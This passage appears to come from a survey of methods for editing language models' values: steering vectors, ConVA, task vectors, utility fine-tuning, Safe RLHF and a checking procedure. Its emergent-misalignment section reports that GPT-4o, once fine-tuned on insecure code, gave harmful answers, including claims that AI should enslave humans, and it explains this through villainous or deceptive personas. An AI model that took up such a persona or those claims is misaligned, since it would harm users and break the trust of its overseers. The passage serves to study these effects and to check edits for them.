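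Liga and colleagues computed a topic direction with a different subtraction, the average hidden state for moral phrases minus the average for phrases about other norms. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", adding this direction raised the probability of words such as "morality" by 6 to 39 percentage points. But when the prompt asked for an evaluation without using the word "morally", adding it lowered the evaluation of every kind of phrase in every model, by 5 to 51% of the usual gap between the better and worse versions. The topic direction pointed partly against the verdict direction, with cosines from −0.01 to −0.47, probably because moral content in these phrases has a negative tone. Subtracting one set of norms from another therefore doesn't guarantee a precise edit.

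The calculation also describes only the edited layer, and later layers can change the outcome. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision and thoroughness, and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a side effect. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several adjusted versions of the cosine explained 23%.

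One reason is that side effects need not be mutual. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the model's ordinary processing carries a direction *v* to a later layer, as *Wv*, and taking the dot product with a probe *r*ⱼ for the other behaviour:

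predicted side effect = *Wv* · *r*ⱼ.

For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the calculation got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Few of the behaviours tested resemble a moral verdict, but a developer could use the same calculation to decide which verdicts to check first.

### Steering towards a named value

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, present ConVA, a method that steers a model towards one of the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as benevolence, tradition, security or hedonism. GPT-4o wrote texts that express a value, then rewrote each one to express the opposite while keeping the scenario and sentence structure. When the researchers simply asked for texts with and without "security",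 the first group kept mentioning digital and financial matters, so a probe trained on these texts would have partly learned those topics.

A linear probe *w* · *h* + *b*, which needs only about 100 such pairs, supplies the direction. ConVA then adds the smallest step that makes the probe's confidence reach a chosen level *P*:

step = [ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) − (*w* · *h* + *b*)] / |*w*|.

If the probe's score is −1, |*w*| is 2 and *P* is 0.9, the step is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. ConVA does not change a hidden state that already passes the threshold, and it intervenes only on prompts that a separate gating network classifies as related to values.

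Three people judged that Llama-2-7B-chat followed the intended value in 79 to 87% of its answers under ConVA, compared with 30 to 43% when a prompt told it to play someone with that value. The model's average score on four subjects from a knowledge test fell from 0.476 to 0.272 without the gate, and to 0.455 with it.

These scores measure damage to the model's knowledge, not to its other values. The gate can't prevent an edit for security from also changing self-direction in a prompt that involves both. The two values are opposed in Schwartz's theory, but Jin and colleagues found that the vectors for them pointed in similar directions.

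Even so, conditional steering suits a model that reaches moral and other value judgments by the same route, since information about the topic can determine when to steer. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reports that conditional steering often works about as well as unconditional steering and has fewer side effects. It also reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, two methods meant to reduce one kind of hallucination had opposite effects on another kind, so a developer who changes methods has to test for side effects again.

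### Whether other values move too

Some researchers have measured how editing one value affects the others, with encouraging results. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes an edit to Qwen3-8B that lowered its ratings of self-direction by 2.96 points and changed its ratings of other values by an average of 0.28, though that average could hide a large shift in one value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the ten-value profiles of two small models before and after targeted edits, and reports that the overall pattern of values stayed the same.

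Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, test whether a model's values change together when it is edited. For each of many scenarios, they calculate how much an edit changed the model's score on each of Schwartz's values, then correlate these changes across scenarios. Suppose an edit targeting security raises conformity in half the scenarios and lowers it in the rest. The average change in conformity could be zero, but if conformity rises in the scenarios where security rises most, the two changes will still be correlated. Correlation can't detect a shift that is the same in every scenario, so they also report each value's average change per unit of change in the targeted value.

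They summarise the correlations in one number, the tax. When they trained Qwen3-4B by direct preference optimization to endorse power less, one saved copy had a gain of 0.120 and a tax of 0.126, while another had a smaller gain, 0.109, and a larger tax, 0.158. The gain alone would not have shown this difference in tax. Both taxes are small. If the total leaves out each value's correlation with itself, as it must to be this low, they correspond to typical correlations of only about 0.04 and 0.05 between two values. The comparison of training methods is unclear, because supervised fine-tuning had the higher gain according to the text, but the highest listed gains are 0.029 for it and 0.125 for preference optimization.

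Schwartz's list of values doesn't cover judgments about grammar, evidence or prices. A model could therefore pass all of these tests even if the moral edit distorted or improved its judgments outside the list. For example, reversing a moral vector made Qwen2.5-7B better at pricing objects.

### Adding and subtracting changes to the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its computations. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a task vector, which a developer can add to the original model or subtract from it. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) used task vectors to reverse a preference between moral values. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on dilemmas that each set two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. In one dilemma, a teenager must decide whether to tell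 their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework.

Subtracting the task vector for "honesty over justice" produced unusable output instead of the expected preference for justice. Training had also taught the model to answer in the required format, and the subtraction reversed that too.

To separate the two lessons, the researchers trained two more models with opposite preferences on a different pair of values. If *i* stands for following the format and *p* for the preference, the two task vectors are roughly *i* + *p* and *i* − *p*, and their average is *i*. The researchers removed the part of the original vector along *i*, reversed the rest, and added *i* back. The resulting 3-billion-parameter models kept at least 97% of the accuracy of direct training, except on honesty and justice in Hindi, where they kept 85%.

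However, combining the vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy" did not produce a model that preferred honesty to autonomy. Its choices were close to random, and the preference vectors were more than 80 degrees apart. If training had moved the three values along a single scale, the combined model should have preferred honesty, because honesty would rank above justice and justice above autonomy. But this is weak evidence against a single scale in the model itself, because each training run used different dilemmas and could have changed different weights for reasons unrelated to value. The accuracy figures also cover only dilemmas about the edited pair, so they don't show whether the edits affected the model's manners or factual knowledge.

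In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences as a whole. Their 373 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. For each pair of outcomes, a larger model played six American citizens with profiles from census data, who voted on which outcome was better. If four of the six preferred the first, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose it with 67% probability. A second training objective kept the fine-tuned model's hidden states on ordinary text close to the originals.

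The model's agreement with the majority vote on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. A measure of how far its decisions maximise its utilities also fell, from 36.6% to 30.0%, so the edit changed the model's preferences but weakened the link between them and its decisions. The method deliberately puts outcomes as different as kayaks and poverty on one scale. This suits a developer who wants to change all of a model's preferences together, but it can't show whether preferences about moral outcomes would have changed alone.

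### One reward or separate rewards

Many chat models learn from a reward model, a network that predicts human approval of a response as a single number. That number combines helpfulness, harm and style, so a response's helpfulness can outweigh its harm. Suppose response A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, and response B scores 6 and 0. If the reward is helpfulness minus half the harm, A scores higher, 7 to 6.

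In Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harm separately, and each set of judgments is used to train its own model. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. With a limit of 1, a model that always answered like A would exceed the limit, however helpful it was. Because the limit applies to the average, a model that occasionally answered like A could still stay below it if enough of its other responses were harmless.

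Separate reward models let the developer see and adjust the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, but they don't ensure that the trained model represents harm separately. The language model still learns from one combined number, because at each step the algorithm maximises helpfulness − λ × harm, and raises λ while harm is above the limit. Training on a narrow preference can also move a general representation. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to favour single words, its value axis shifted.

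Training can create a link between two behaviours that did not exist before. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second behaviour at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning had coupled the two, steering towards the first also produced the second. The experiment used only ten questions per condition, but it gives developers a reason to retest for spillover after any later training.

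### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a much more severe spillover, which they described in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, in some cases saying that AI should enslave humans. The harm did not spread when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Anna Soligo and colleagues later found that models misaligned in separate training runs converged on nearly the same direction in their hidden states, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

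A shared representation of value could explain this. Giving someone flawed code without a warning is bad, and a model that learns to favour doing so might come to favour bad things in general. The rival explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes this view, the Persona Selection Model. On this view, learning to insert security flaws is evidence that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic, and the model then acts like such an assistant everywhere.

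Betley's experiment with the security class fits both explanations, since flawed code that a student has asked for is neither bad nor a sign of malice. But if training had reversed the model's measure of good and bad, the model should approve of its harmful answers and misjudge manners and prose too, whereas a model playing a villain could still judge all of these correctly. The same paper cites evidence that misaligned models' self-assessments track how misaligned they are, which is easier to explain if they have kept the standard they violate.

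Evidence from inside the models also supports an explanation based on characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after harmful training. The training strengthened sparse-autoencoder features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features associated with being an assistant. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that researchers can find the relevant directions before any harmful training, so the training seems to use a character the model already had.

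The method of fine-tuning affects how far the harm spreads. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a small number of dimensions, called its rank. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at higher ranks taught it to write insecure code more precisely and strengthened the misaligned persona less. This may be because adopting an existing bad character is the easiest way to write bad code at low rank, while higher ranks leave room for a mechanism specific to code. Smaller models did not show the same pattern. If the explanation is right, a low-rank edit to a large model may spread further than a higher-rank one.

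Neither explanation accounts for everything. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that harmful training affects answers to some questions more than others, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the training predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires correctly in character, to see whether the misalignment still appears. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that most of this effect came from differences in response length. It also found only limited evidence of stable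 internal signs of misalignment.

The direct evidence better supports the persona explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shared representation of value. In Gemma, an evil persona reversed the readings of a preference vector, so the persona may determine what the model favours while a shared representation of value turns those preferences into choices. A direct test would compare a model's verdicts on morality, manners and prose, and the probes for each, before and after harmful training. If only the persona has changed, the model should still give its original verdicts when asked outside the role.

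### A procedure for checking an edit

A developer who wants the model to take cruelty to animals more seriously could proceed as follows.

1. Name the target as behaviour. "More seriously" might mean harsher verdicts, more warnings or more refusals, and each needs its own test questions, written before the edit.
2. Choose competitors, meaning other things the edit might change instead. For this edit they include theft, bad manners, imprudence, sad events in which nobody does wrong, and a plain tendency to answer "wrong". Build a direction or training set for each in the same way as for the target. Without this step, researchers could have taken the interchangeable vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics for two separate controls.
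3. Measure the overlap between the target and each competitor. Re-estimate the target's own direction from new examples to see how high a cosine the data allow. Use the results to decide what to test most carefully, not to declare the edit safe.
4. Make the edit at several strengths, alongside a random edit of the same size or the same amount of training on harmless text. A clean separation between good and bad examples is no substitute for trying the edit. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between that separation and how well steering worked.
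5. Test moral verdicts, matched verdicts about other norms, factual questions, and choices between harmless tasks. Count unexpected improvements as well as damage, since both show that the edit reached something else.
6. Test action separately. Give the model a job in which ignoring an animal's suffering would pay, and see what it does. Tests with several agents can reveal more. In simulated communities of agents, *Human Values Matter* (2026) reports that strengthening a value and removing it often had opposite effects on behaviour such as betrayal and deception. An edit aimed at choices needs the verdict tests too, because steering Gemma's task preferences changed which ethical problems it reported.

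The pattern of failures then suggests what went wrong.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on everything become harsher | The edit moved a shared verdict direction, or made negative words more likely | Reverse the questions, then restrict the edit to text about animals |
| The model condemns dog fighting but still helps to organise a fight | Verdicts and choices depend on different mechanisms | Add examples of choices and repeat every test |
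| Nothing changes once the overlap is gone | The remainder is mostly noise, or the answer depends on the shared part | Use a conditional edit instead of a longer step |
| The model protects dogs but not octopuses | The edit learned the examples' subject or wording | Use more varied examples |
| The model becomes hostile or preachy on unrelated subjects | Training changed its persona | Ask it to describe itself, compare it with known persona directions, and retrain with ordinary conversations mixed in |

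The developer can tell the two causes in the first row apart by reversing the questions, because a model that has only learned to say "no" will also say it more often when asked whether snubbing a host is unacceptable.
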